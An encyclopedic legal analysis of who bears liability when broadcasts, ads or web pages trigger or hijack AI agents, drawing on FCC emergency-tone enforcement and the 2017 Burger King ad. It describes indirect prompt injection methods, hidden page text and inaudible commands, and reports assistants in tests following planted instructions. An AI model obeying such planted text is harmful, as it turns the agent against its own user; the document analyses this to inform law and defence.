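# Liability for Content That Triggers or Hijacks AI Agents

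## How outside content can trigger or hijack an AI agent

Liability for content that triggers or hijacks AI agents concerns who is legally responsible when a broadcast, advertisement or web page causes someone else's AI agent to act. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. To do this, it has to process material produced by other people, and it sometimes acts on words in that material as though they came from its user. Whoever produced the material may have intended this, or may not have known that an AI agent would process it.

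*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the system must perceive its surroundings, keep track of what has happened over several turns, plan and carry out sequences of actions, and change its environment through tools or other agents. The question of liability arises because of the tools, since a planted sentence that makes a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent with a payment tool spend money.

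The smart speakers of 2017 would fail Chu's test because they carried out one command at a time and did no planning. They are still relevant because they already acted on sound from anyone in the room or on the television, including by making purchases.

### From wake phrase to action

A voice assistant waits most of the time for a wake phrase, the words that make it start listening for a command. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, and by default it stores and sends nothing until it finds a match or someone presses a button. Then a light comes on and the speaker streams a recording to Amazon's servers, which transcribe it, interpret the request, carry it out and send back a response.

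That basic sequence doesn't check who spoke. Apple describes a longer sequence for Siri. A small, low-power detector runs all the time and discards audio without the phrase. A larger model re-checks whatever gets through. On personal devices such as the iPhone, a third component compares the voice with samples the owner recorded during set-up. A last check looks at the whole utterance to judge whether the person was addressing the assistant, since people also say "Siri" in ordinary conversation. A smart speaker that serves a whole household, including guests, can't rely on the owner's voice in the same way.

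The wake word also offers less protection than it used to. Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets a user make further requests without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa. While the device is listening for a follow-up, sound from a television doesn't need to include the wake word to trigger it.

### One stream of text

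Agents that work with text lack even that gate. Such an agent relies on a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text. The agent combines its maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page it has just opened into one sequence, which the model continues.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on websites, in which the attacker types database commands into a form field. The fix for that attack was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In his example, a recruiter asks a model to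 score CVs, and the model treats a hidden line in one candidate's CV, asking for approval, as an instruction.

Developers label the text a model reads, marking one stretch as the user's words and another as a web page that the model should use but never obey. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The best evidence so far on why they fail comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). The researchers trained small classifiers on models' internal states to measure which source a model assigned to each stretch of text. Models assigned text that sounded like a user's request to the user, even when a label marked it as outside material. The measurement also predicted behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data,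 the success rate ranged from 2% where confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In one of the experiments by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models ignored plain planted commands at least 98% of the time, but nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority for the outsider's benefit. Older confused deputies could be repaired, but he argues that designers can only reduce the odds of the model making a mistake and limit the damage.

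Two small demonstrations from late 2026 show that a model can receive text from a document that a person reading it would not see. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put up a fake council page about bin collections containing six planted instructions, most of them invisible to a human reader. The software that extracts text from pages dropped two and passed on four as ordinary page text. The model received the £52 subscription price that a person would have seen, along with a request to tell the user that the subscription was free. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two current assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with an extra problem that did not appear on the printed page. Both recognized that something about the document was odd but solved the extra problem anyway.

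The general name for what happened in both is ambient injection: instructions reach an agent through what it hears, sees or reads, and not from its user. Where the instruction sits in a page, file or message that the agent processes, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection. (In the direct kind, the user types the hostile text.)

### The parties

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) traces the term "prompt injection" to a third party entering what had been a conversation between a user and an AI. A legal analysis has to consider more than these three parties. The Frontier Model Forum spreads responsibility for security over developers, businesses that deploy agents, tool suppliers, third parties such as merchants and host sites, and users. These are the people who can help prevent an accident, who are not necessarily the people who might have to pay for one. The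 list has no separate category for the person who wrote the offending content, or for a victim who had nothing to do with the agent.

For liability, it is more useful to distinguish five roles. The author creates the content that triggers or hijacks the agent. The carrier, such as a broadcaster, platform, web host or advertising network, passes on content that someone else made. The agent maker builds and supplies the agent or voice assistant. The fourth role is the person at home or the business that runs the agent. The fifth is whoever suffers the loss, who need not be the user. For example, if an agent wrongly recommends one shop over another, the second shop loses a sale and may never find out why.

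The author of an instruction often also runs the site where it appears. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the instructions they found in a large web crawl by who had put them there. Site operators had placed about 81% themselves, which makes them authors, with at most a hosting company as carrier. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had contributed to a platform, such as job postings, and under 2% were in comments and similar user posts. Sites that unknowingly carry a stranger's instruction are therefore less common, at least on the public web, but they raise much harder legal questions.

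### From accident to hijack

To trigger a device or agent is to make it act when its user did not ask it to, whether or not any harm follows. This is often unintentional. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* uses the term "false wake", and Amazon's *Implement Wake Word Verification* names "election" and "Alexis" among the words that can cause one. Apple lists three ways a device can be activated unintentionally: the owner says something similar to the wake phrase, another person says the phrase itself, or another person says something similar. A voice on television can activate a device in either of the last two ways. If it says the actual wake word, the detector has matched the sound correctly, but the device wrongly treats the words as addressed to it.

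In open deliberate triggering, the author wants other people's devices to respond and says so in words that everyone in the room can hear. An annoyed listener therefore knows at once what happened and whom to blame.

A concealed instruction is one that a machine can read or hear but a person ordinarily cannot notice. Such an instruction can be harmless, as Howard's extra problem was. In 2026, Google searched a public archive of the web for concealed instructions and found pranks that asked an assistant to change its tone, as well as requests from site owners for AI summaries to add relevant context for readers.

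Hijacking means that the agent pursues the content author's aim instead of its user's. OpenAI's example is an apartment search in which one listing contains text meant to get that listing picked regardless of the user's criteria. The text doesn't have to be hidden. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a fully legible email that reads like routine office correspondence. In testing, it got an assistant to follow its instructions half of the time.

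That leaves ordinary persuasion, which agents will meet on commercial pages. A seller might praise a vacuum cleaner without mentioning its weak battery, and the agent might give that praise some weight when answering the user's question. The agent may answer badly, but it is still trying to answer that question. On this view, content hijacks an agent when it replaces the user's goal with another one, not when it only influences how the agent pursues the user's goal.

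In practice the line is blurry, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case close to it. A seller could add text addressed to the agent to the material about its own product. The seller could not alter the product facts, see the user's private information or give the agent new powers, and the user kept the final decision. The text told the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with whatever the agent knew about the user, and offer help with adopting it. The paper still classes this as injection, because permission to publish product content "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent". With GPT-5 as the assistant, acceptance of the product rose in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user, by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments. The users were themselves AI models, so the size of the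 effect on people is unknown.

That suggests a test that treats describing the product as persuasion and giving orders to the agent as hijacking. The test catches the clear cases but misses attacks that contain no orders. For example, a false statement that the user has already approved a transfer can lead the agent to move money. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and compares the agent to a customer service worker whom callers regularly try to mislead. OpenAI says that spotting such text becomes the same very difficult problem as spotting a lie.

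### Six cases

Two of the following cases happened. The other four are constructed, three of them from things that researchers have found on the web.

In January 2017 Jim Patton, a presenter in San Diego, commented on air about a six-year-old in Dallas who had ordered a doll's house through her family's Echo. He said that he loved the little girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". According to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, his remark reportedly activated Echo devices in some viewers' homes, which tried to place their own orders. Snopes (2017) could not confirm that any unwanted doll's houses resulted, and noted that a viewer would still have had to answer "yes" when Alexa asked for confirmation.

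In April 2017 Burger King ran a 15-second television spot in which an actor playing an employee says he has too little time to list what is in a Whopper. He then speaks the wake phrase for Google's assistant and asks a question about the burger (Kell, 2017, *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). The advertising agency's award entry, published by Cannes Lions (2017), states that the spot was meant to activate Google Home speakers and that it set off thousands of them. The speakers read out an answer but did not buy anything.

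In a hypothetical case, a podcast episode contains a command to buy a product, which a voice assistant in the room can detect but listeners cannot hear. Someone who profits from the sale mixed the command into the audio, and the platform that distributes the episode does not know about it. The household has set no control on voice purchases, so the assistant places the order and the household pays. Laboratory work on hidden voice commands makes this scenario plausible.

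For example, an online shop hides text on its product page telling AI agents to recommend the shop over its competitors. A user asks an agent for the best product at a given price, the agent follows the hidden text, and the user buys something that works but is not the best match. Google and Khodayari et al. both found real pages that promote a business or product this way.

A website owner hides text asking scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) to stop and leave the content alone. A company's agent reads the request and abandons its task. The request is a defensive instruction, meaning text that a site owner addresses to agents to repel, limit or detect them. Both studies found plenty of these instructions. This case involves only a request, but some real examples go further. Google describes one that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

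A stranger posts a comment on an honest business's website. An agent with standing permission to pay its user's bills visits the site, processes the comment along with everything else, and sends the payment to the stranger. The business neither wrote the comment nor noticed it. This case combines details from two sources. OpenAI lists comments and reviews as places where hostile instructions may appear, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found sites hiding text to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. Unlike the agent in this case, OpenAI's own agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase.

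| Case | Author | Carrier | Who runs the agent | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsreader | The presenter | The television station | Viewers at home | Viewers, if an order goes through |
| Advertisement | Burger King and its agency | Broadcasters | Viewers at home | Viewers, by the interruption |
| Podcast | Whoever mixed in the order | The podcast platform | A household | The household |
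| Shop page | The shop | The shop's web host | A shopper | The shopper and rival shops |
| Site owner | The site owner | The site's web host | A company collecting pages | That company |
| Comment | The stranger | The business whose site it is | The person paying | The payer, or the business if its bill stays unpaid |

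## Banning a signal outright: false emergency alert tones

Since 1994 American law has forbidden anyone to broadcast the tones of the national emergency alert system when there is no emergency, partly because the tones set off other people's equipment. The tones are a reserved signal, a sound or code that the law allows only for stated uses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable in the United States, has penalized companies for playing them in a film trailer, a football joke and a radio newscast. The ban is the bluntest legal precedent for content that triggers AI agents, because the FCC doesn't have to show that anyone was frightened, that any equipment responded or that the company meant to deceive.

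### Tones that operate equipment

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) lets the president and other federal, state and local authorities interrupt radio, television, cable and satellite programs with a warning. The FCC's *False, Fraudulent, or Unauthorized Use of the Emergency Alert System* (2019), an advisory to broadcasters, describes an alert as a message in four parts. The first part is the header codes, three bursts of sound that encode the type of emergency, the area and the duration. The second is the attention signal, two tones played at once to make people stop and listen. The third is a spoken message, and the fourth is a set of closing codes that prompts stations to return to their programs.

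The attention signal and the spoken message are for people, and the codes are for machines. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) explains how an audio alert spreads along a "daisy chain". A station's equipment monitors other stations' broadcasts for header codes. If the area in the codes matches one the station has programmed in, the equipment retransmits the alert, codes included. The next station's equipment does the same, and so on until the alert has covered the area. The code for a national emergency takes priority over all other programming, and modern equipment gives it that priority automatically.

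Nothing in the audio codes proves who sent them. Alerts that stations receive over the internet from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) carry a digital signature that lets equipment verify the sender. The older audio alerts don't, because data encoded as sound takes a long time to play. An advisory council to the FCC calculated in 2018 that a signature could add 8.6 seconds to an alert, and each station along the chain might add its own delay. The FCC asked for comments on adding signatures to audio alerts in June 2026. It has no plans to retire the unsigned system, which still works when the internet is down. Equipment that receives audio alerts will therefore act on a properly formed code from anyone, much as a shared smart speaker will act on any voice, and the law is meant to keep such codes off the air.

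### What the ban covers

The FCC gives two reasons for the ban. False codes can trigger equipment, which spreads false information and can lock out a real alert. People who keep hearing the tones in jokes and advertisements may also learn to ignore them, which the FCC calls "alert fatigue."

The ban is in section 11.45(a) of the FCC's rules, in Title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It begins with "no person", so it applies to far more than licensed stations. In 2014 the FCC cited SM Radio Productions, which, according to the FCC (2015), had put an alert tone in a commercial for a comedy tour. SM Radio had sent the material to the satellite service Sirius XM, which transmitted it to listeners. The FCC did not fine SM Radio, probably because of section 503(b)(5) of the Communications Act. That section generally requires the FCC to warn a person who holds no license before fining them,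 and then allows a fine only if the person repeats the conduct.

A person breaks the rule by transmitting a tone or by causing someone else to transmit it. A station is therefore covered even if someone else put the tone into the program it airs, which is stricter than American law usually is toward those who pass on other people's content. A network is also covered when it supplies a program containing the tone to stations it doesn't own.

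The rule bans the codes, the attention signal, and any recording or simulation of either. The FCC treats a sound as a simulation if an average listener could reasonably mistake it for the real thing. Sirens, bells and klaxons don't count. Producers who try to comply can still break the rule. The producers of a 2018 episode of the sitcom *Young Sheldon* altered the alert sound, but the FCC decided that it "still audibly resembled actual EAS tones", according to In Compliance's *More Fines for Misuse of Emergency Alert System Tones*. Because the test depends only on human listeners, a sound can be an illegal simulation even if no equipment would respond to it.

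The rules permit the tones only in a real emergency, an authorized test, or a public service announcement about the alert system. Stations may run up to two tests a year with live codes if they tell the public first. The announcements must explain why the tones are playing, and the use must be "technically harmless". Broadcasters may play the real attention signal in the announcements, but they may use only a FEMA-supplied simulation of the codes, so people can hear the warning without machines acting on it.

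### Liability without harm or deceit

A violation of section 11.45(a) requires no harm, as the FCC notes in its advisory. The FCC also held that it requires no intent to deceive in a 2015 order against the cable programmers Viacom and ESPN, and repeated that position in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023), which proposed a fine for the Fox television company. The FCC bases this position on the rule's text, which bans the tones in "any circumstance" outside the listed uses, without reference to the speaker's purpose.

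For a violation to lead to a fine, which the Communications Act calls a forfeiture, it must be willful or repeated. The Act defines "willful" as "the conscious and deliberate commission or omission of such ...", whether or not the person meant to break the law. According to a congressional report on the definition, the licensee must have known "that he was doing the act in question". A producer who adds an alert tone as a joke, without knowing that a rule exists, has therefore acted willfully. "Repeated" is even easier to satisfy, since it means more than once, or for more than one day if the act is continuous. A company that airs the same trailer twice meets that condition regardless of its intent.

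This comes close to strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. How close depends on whether "the act in question" is airing the program or airing the tone. A station that unknowingly airs a tone in a supplier's documentary acts willfully only under the first reading. The FCC's advisory suggests that reading, because it applies the ban to stations that carry other people's programs and makes no exception for those that didn't know about the tone.

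The FCC's rule on broadcast hoaxes, section 73.1217, is much harder to break. It applies only to broadcast licensees and permit holders, and only to false information about a crime or catastrophe. The broadcaster must know the information is false, and it must be foreseeable that the broadcast will cause substantial public harm. The broadcast must then directly cause such harm, which must begin immediately and either actually damage property, health or safety, or divert police and other services from their duties. A false alert that only annoys a million people, or that sets off equipment in several states without diverting emergency services, would probably not qualify.

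Section 325(a) of the Communications Act falls between the two. It forbids anyone to "knowingly" send false or fraudulent distress signals, whether or not they cause harm. For a while, the FCC relied mainly on this section to act against false alerts.

### From a fake nuclear attack to a specific rule

Regulators were slow to act against frightening broadcasts. In 1938, Orson Welles's radio drama *The War of the Worlds* presented a Martian invasion as news bulletins. The FCC investigated but closed the matter after some apologies and a promise from the network, and Congress passed no law, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *False EAS Alerts*.

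A St. Louis case led toward the present rule. A radio station owned by Emmis Broadcasting announced, over the sound of civil defense sirens, that the United States was under nuclear attack. It also played a tone that listeners mistook for the signal of the Emergency Broadcast System, the predecessor of today's system. The tone was an ordinary broadcast "bleep" rather than the system's two-tone signal, so no alert equipment responded. The FCC had no rule about alert tones in 1991, so it found the station apparently liable under section 325(a) for a false distress signal. It treated the damage to public trust in the warning system as an aggravating factor, using the phrase "cry wolf".

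Emmis was an easy case under a general law because the station had told people that bombs were on their way. A trailer or sketch that uses the tone is a much less obvious distress signal. The FCC proposed a specific ban in 1992 and adopted it in 1994. It acknowledged that laws against false distress signals and hoaxes already existed, but said it needed a rule that "directly addresses the proper use of EAS codes and Tones". After the change, the FCC mostly had to establish what sound had been broadcast, which a recording can show, rather than what the broadcaster knew or what listeners believed.

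### The old recording that set off a cascade

The case most like the hijacking of an AI agent was an accident. On the morning of October 24, 2014, Bobby Bones, the host of a syndicated country radio show, was talking about an alert test in Washington, DC, that had interrupted a critical moment of a World Series game. According to the FCC's *Order* (2015), the show played the wrong clip to go with the story. The clip came from the first nationwide test of the alert system, on November 9, 2011, and contained the code for a national emergency.

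More than 70 stations carried the show. Equipment at other stations that monitored some of these broadcasts detected the code. The header included the date of the 2011 test, so receivers could have identified the alert as out of date by checking it against the clock. Some didn't check because their owners had not switched on a setting called "strict time". Those receivers treated the recording as a live message from the president and retransmitted it, codes included, which set off receivers further along the chain and spread false alerts across several states.

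The show's parent company, iHeartCommunications, admitted the violation and paid $1 million. It also agreed to switch its own receivers to strict time and to make reasonable best efforts to delete alert tones from its playback systems. The FCC described other stations' lax settings in some detail, but the order didn't treat them as an excuse for iHeart or a reason to reduce the payment. An author whose web page hijacks an AI agent will want to blame the agent for being gullible, but in the iHeart case a receiver's failure to make an easy check didn't shift responsibility away from the sender.

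iHeart might well have avoided liability under the hoax rule, because Bones was commenting on a real test and the order mentions no damage to property or health and no diversion of emergency services.

### The other cases

A trailer for the film *Olympus Has Fallen* led to the largest group of fines. It ran on cable channels in March 2013 and used real alert codes as well as the attention signal, along with images of terrorists and the words "THIS IS NOT A TEST". It aired 108 times on Viacom's networks, 38 times on NBCUniversal's and 13 times on ESPN's, according to CommLawCenter. Viacom's advertisement reviewers and staff at the other companies had approved it, according to CommLawBlog's *This Should Get Your Attention II* (2014).

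| Year | Company | What it aired | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | NBCUniversal | Film trailer, 38 times | $530,000 | Paid |
| 2014 | Pathfinder | Advertisement | $46,000 | Settled |
| 2015 | Viacom | The same film trailer, 108 times | $1,120,000 | Upheld by the FCC, paid |
| 2015 | ESPN | The same film trailer, 13 times | $280,000 | Upheld by the FCC, paid |
| 2015 | iHeart | Old test recording in a talk segment | $1,000,000 | Settled |
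| 2017 | TEGNA | Football promotion, four times on one station | $55,000 | Settled |
| 2023 | Fox | Comic football promotion on 18 stations | $504,000 | Paid |
| 2024 | ESPN | Basketball promotion, six times | $146,976 | Proposed |
| 2024 | Paramount | Sitcom, entertainment show and radio newscast | $244,952 | Settled |
| 2025 | American Public Media | BBC documentary about a tornado | $86,400 | Settled |

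The Fox case best shows how the FCC calculates a fine. Fox's promotion for a football game contained about three seconds of the attention signal, which someone had taken from a YouTube video. The FCC multiplied its standard $8,000 per transmission by the 18 stations Fox owned, which came to $144,000. It then raised the fine to $504,000 because the stations had a very large audience and Fox had used a safety signal to advertise itself. Another reason for the increase was that Fox had sent the segment to 190 affiliated stations and two sports radio services, although the time limit for fining those acts had expired.

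When the FCC sets a penalty, it considers the number of airings, the period they covered, the size of the audience and the effect on public safety, including whether a broadcast set off the alert system. These factors help explain why iHeart paid $1 million for a single broadcast while TEGNA, according to CommLawBlog's *FCC Imposes $55,000 Fine for Inappropriate Use of EAS Tones* (2017), paid $55,000 for four. A broadcaster is still liable if its tones did no damage, but it will probably pay less.

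Earlier violations also count. In October 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed fining ESPN the statutory maximum of $24,496 for each of its six airings. It was the company's third case. ESPN had paid $280,000 in 2015 and $20,000 in 2021, according to Front Office Sports' *FCC Proposes $146K ESPN Fine for Using Emergency Tones in NBA Promo*.

The most recent settlements have little to do with advertising. Paramount settled in December 2024, according to the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2024). TV Tech's *FCC Fines Paramount Global $244,952 for Emergency Alert Violations* describes the three programs covered: an episode of *Young Sheldon* in which the characters drive toward a tornado, *Entertainment Tonight*, which used about one second of tones, and a CBS radio news item about an event at Universal Studios, which used about three seconds.

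A year later American Public Media settled over a BBC history program about the widest tornado on record. According to the FCC's *Order* (2025), the program aired in May 2023 on 46 stations in the same group and about 500 others. It contained alert tones in two places, along with audio from a tornado warning. American Public Media was penalized as the distributor, since the BBC had made the program. The company admitted the facts and agreed to make a "voluntary contribution" to the Treasury.

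The FCC's *Order* (2026) records a settlement with the owner of a Texas television station over the station's missed national tests of the alert system, not over misuse of alert tones.

### What broadcasters have argued

Viacom and ESPN argued that they lacked adequate notice that the rule applied to them, because they supply channels that other companies deliver to viewers. The FCC answered that the words "cause to transmit" plainly cover programmers, and it upheld both fines.

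Fox described its promotion as a short comic advertisement. The FCC replied that the "comedic tone" did not "alter or neutralize" the false warning, because the tones were clearly audible and easy to recognize. The tones lasted three seconds, less than a real attention signal, but the FCC said this made no difference because their frequencies, pitch and timbre were the same. Fox also had a written policy against using the tones, and admitted that nobody who made or reviewed the segment had fully understood it. The FCC cited the policy as evidence that the company had known the rules. Fox had reported the broadcast to the FCC by email, but the FCC did not reduce the penalty for this, because stations must report a false alert within 24 hours of discovering it.

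Comedy had already failed as an excuse in 2019, when ABC settled over a sketch on the talk show *Jimmy Kimmel Live!*. The settlement was one of several in an FCC announcement that AllOnGeorgia reprinted.

The FCC's order against Viacom and ESPN states that the rule makes no exception for "dramatic" uses. But in its settlement, Paramount admitted violations only for the newscast and the entertainment show. For the sitcom, it admitted only certain facts, which may mean that it still thought a scripted tornado scene was lawful.

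These defenses rest on a free-speech argument that the case documents do little to resolve. The Fox notice contains no ruling on the First Amendment. The argument for the ban is that it restricts a sound, regardless of the message the sound accompanies. A playwright can still write a tornado scene with a siren, and a comedian can still mock the alert system. American courts usually uphold such a restriction if it serves an important public purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. I expect almost any court would uphold the ban on the header codes under that test, because the codes operate machines.

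The argument is much weaker for one second of the attention signal in an entertainment show. That sound doesn't activate any equipment, and few viewers would take it for a warning. Only alert fatigue can justify a fine in that case, and the Fox notice supports it with earlier FCC documents, not measurements. A fine is even harder to justify for news, because a journalist reporting on a false alarm has an obvious reason to play it. The companies in these cases have generally paid or settled, so the broad reading of the rule is largely the FCC's own.

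### Fines without a jury

Until June 2026, it was unclear whether the FCC could keep imposing fines this way. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not penalize fraud in its own tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the defendant to a jury. AT&T and Verizon then made the same argument against FCC fines of about $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. Two appeals courts sided with the FCC in such cases, and one sided with AT&T.

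On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that an FCC fine is not binding. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins, and the company can have a jury at that trial. No interest builds up before then, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. At the trial, the Court wrote, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2026). Justice Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because the companies had paid in the belief that they had to. He would have given them their money back and another chance to respond.

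The FCC therefore keeps its power to fine, but a broadcaster now knows that it can refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may do so, and points out that the department might not sue in every case. At trial, a court could decide, without deferring to the FCC, whether a one-second clip is really a simulation or whether a news report deserves an exception. But a trial could easily cost more than a $55,000 fine. *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels* (Coats, 2026) reports that the maximum fines stayed at their 2025 levels in 2026 because a government shutdown had delayed the inflation data the FCC needs for its annual increase.

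### When the speaker is a hacker

Fines work on companies that the FCC can find, but they do little to stop intruders, who have been putting false alerts on the air for more than a decade. In one early case, intruders warned viewers in several states that the dead were rising from their graves, as a commissioner recalled in a statement published by the FCC (2026). In late 2025 and into 2026, intruders took over poorly secured equipment at radio stations and broadcast alert tones along with an offensive song.

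In June 2026, the FCC responded by requiring the stations to replace default passwords with strong ones, install security updates promptly and keep their equipment behind a firewall or something equivalent. An equipment maker had suggested that manufacturers should have security duties too, but the FCC placed primary responsibility on stations because most of the weaknesses came from how they had set up and maintained their equipment. It also dropped an earlier proposal for much broader security plans. Some broadcasters had objected that such plans could expose a station to strict liability after a cyberattack.

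The FCC now imposes a near-automatic penalty on those who choose to air the tones and requires specific precautions from those whose equipment an intruder might use. Rules for AI agents would need a similar combination, since the people most eager to steal from an agent's user are unlikely to worry about a fine.

### How far the analogy reaches

Section 11.45(a) protects sounds that can be specified exactly. The attention signal is two tones, at 853 and 960 hertz, and the codes have a published format. Hardly anyone needs these sounds for anything except alerts, so banning any other use restricts little ordinary speech.

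Instructions that hijack an AI agent have no fixed form, and some read like ordinary office email. People could evade a list of forbidden sentences by rephrasing them. Lawmakers could try to reserve a marker for genuine commands, but today's models don't reliably follow the markers they already have.

Wake phrases look more promising because there are only a few of them and they serve a similar function to the header codes. But they are also names. Alexa is a woman's name and the name of a product that people discuss on the radio, and Amazon chose it. The government reserved a sound that it had created itself, and did so for a public purpose. Reserving wake phrases would restrict everyone's use of ordinary words to protect a private company's design. Also, only one of the FCC's two reasons carries over neatly. A false wake phrase can trigger a device, but hearing false wake phrases repeatedly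 doesn't make the device less likely to respond.

The speakers are just as different. The alert system has more than 27,000 stations and other providers, according to the National Association of Broadcasters. The FCC knows who they are, many of them hold licenses they want to keep, and they have to report their own false alerts, whereas anyone can put up a web page. Even in the Fox case, the FCC noted that Fox had posted the segment on Twitter, Instagram and Facebook but didn't list those posts among the violations.

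If lawmakers copied the tone ban anyway and prohibited broadcasting a wake phrase followed by a command, Burger King would be liable because it chose the words deliberately. The humor would be no defense, and nobody would have to prove that any smart speaker had responded. That result is sensible for an advertiser who wants to activate strangers' devices.

Jim Patton, the San Diego presenter, would also break such a rule if his remark counted as a command, and a device reportedly treated it as one. He spoke on purpose, and his innocent reason would matter no more than CBS's did when its newscast played three seconds of an alert. But Patton could hardly have told his story without naming the device, while CBS could have left out the tone. A rule that treats Patton like Burger King is therefore too broad.

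The average-listener test would not cover the podcast with the inaudible order, because listeners can't be misled by a sound they can't hear. The test would have to be based on what a device would detect, which could change with every software update. The platform would also be liable for transmitting the order, even though it knew nothing about it.

Unlike emergency alerts, written instructions to agents have no distinctive signal that the law could reserve. A ban that covered a shop telling agents to recommend the shop would have to cover any text addressed to an agent, including a site owner's request that scrapers leave. In the comment case, the stranger who planted the payment instruction might never be found. A rule against transmitting such instructions would then make the honest business that displayed the comment liable, because it would be easy to find.

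## Advertisements that spoke to other people's devices

In 2017, Burger King used a voice assistant's wake phrase to make strangers' speakers recite its advertising. No law at the time reserved wake phrases the way FCC rules reserve alert tones. Burger King acted openly, and the speakers' responses cost nobody any money. The campaign therefore raises the narrow question of whether it is wrong simply to address a device without its owner's consent.

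### The Burger King campaign

The commercial came out on April 12, 2017. According to Sophos News (2017), the actor asked the speakers, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The wording was awkward because "What is a Whopper?" produced a definition of the word, while the longer version made a Google Home speaker read out the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the burger.

Burger King had apparently prepared that sentence. For years the article had opened by calling the Whopper the chain's signature hamburger. About a week before the launch, a user named Fermachado123 replaced this with the line Kell heard the speakers recite, about a "flame-grilled patty made with 100% beef with no preservatives or fillers". Burger King's head of brand management was named Fernando Machado. The company neither confirmed nor denied that he made the edit, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

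Eleven volunteer Wikipedia editors signed an open letter protesting that Burger King had put promotional text into an article, according to Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017). They reminded the company that paid editors must disclose who pays them, and asked for an apology and a list of any other accounts the company had used.

Members of the public rewrote the entry too. One version listed cyanide among the ingredients, and another included a "medium-sized child". A writer for the technology site The Verge had tried an edit before the official release, and Google Home was reading out the new text within minutes. Burger King had triggered thousands of devices but could not control what they read out.

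Google blocked the advertisement about three hours after its release. Google made the change on its own servers, according to E-Commerce Times, so the commercial still activated the speaker, which sent the question to Google but received no answer. A person in the room who asked the same question still got an answer.

That night Burger King ran new versions during two late-night talk shows, and a spokeswoman said that they "100% triggered" the speakers. Adland's *Burger King redubs "Connected Whopper" ad, triggers Google devices again* counted at least three new recordings, including one in a woman's voice and one in a very high-pitched voice. Marketing Dive reported that the company had prepared such alternatives in advance. Burger King may have believed that morning that it was welcome to activate people's speakers, but by the evening it knew that the speaker's maker had blocked the advertisement,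 and it used a different recording to get around the block.

No regulator seems to have acted. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, concluded that nothing in the law appeared to stop another company from doing the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, declined to comment. It had earlier turned down a request from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, to investigate always-listening devices. Some critics called the advertisement hacking, but whether it broke computer-crime law is separate from whether an advertiser should be allowed to do it.

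The stunt benefited Burger King commercially. The company reported a 300% rise in Twitter conversation from the previous day, and Adland presented the stunt as typical of the work that made Burger King marketer of the year at the Cannes Lions advertising festival.

### Other broadcasts that woke devices

Toyota ran radio advertisements in Sweden in 2015 that gave commands to drivers' phones, before the Whopper commercial, which several news reports called the first deliberate attempt of its kind. Toyota's advertisements, described in Saatchi & Saatchi's *A SIRIous Safety Message*, ran at rush hour in the week before the summer holidays. One addressed iPhones and the other addressed Android phones. Each told the phone to switch on airplane mode so that the driver would stop using it. The command worked on an iPhone only if the phone was plugged in.

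Toyota had a much better motive than Burger King, but its advertisement did more to the device. It put iPhones in airplane mode, which also turned off Siri, as Cult of Mac pointed out, so owners could not reverse the command by voice. A driver who wanted to reconnect had to pick up the phone, which the campaign was meant to prevent.

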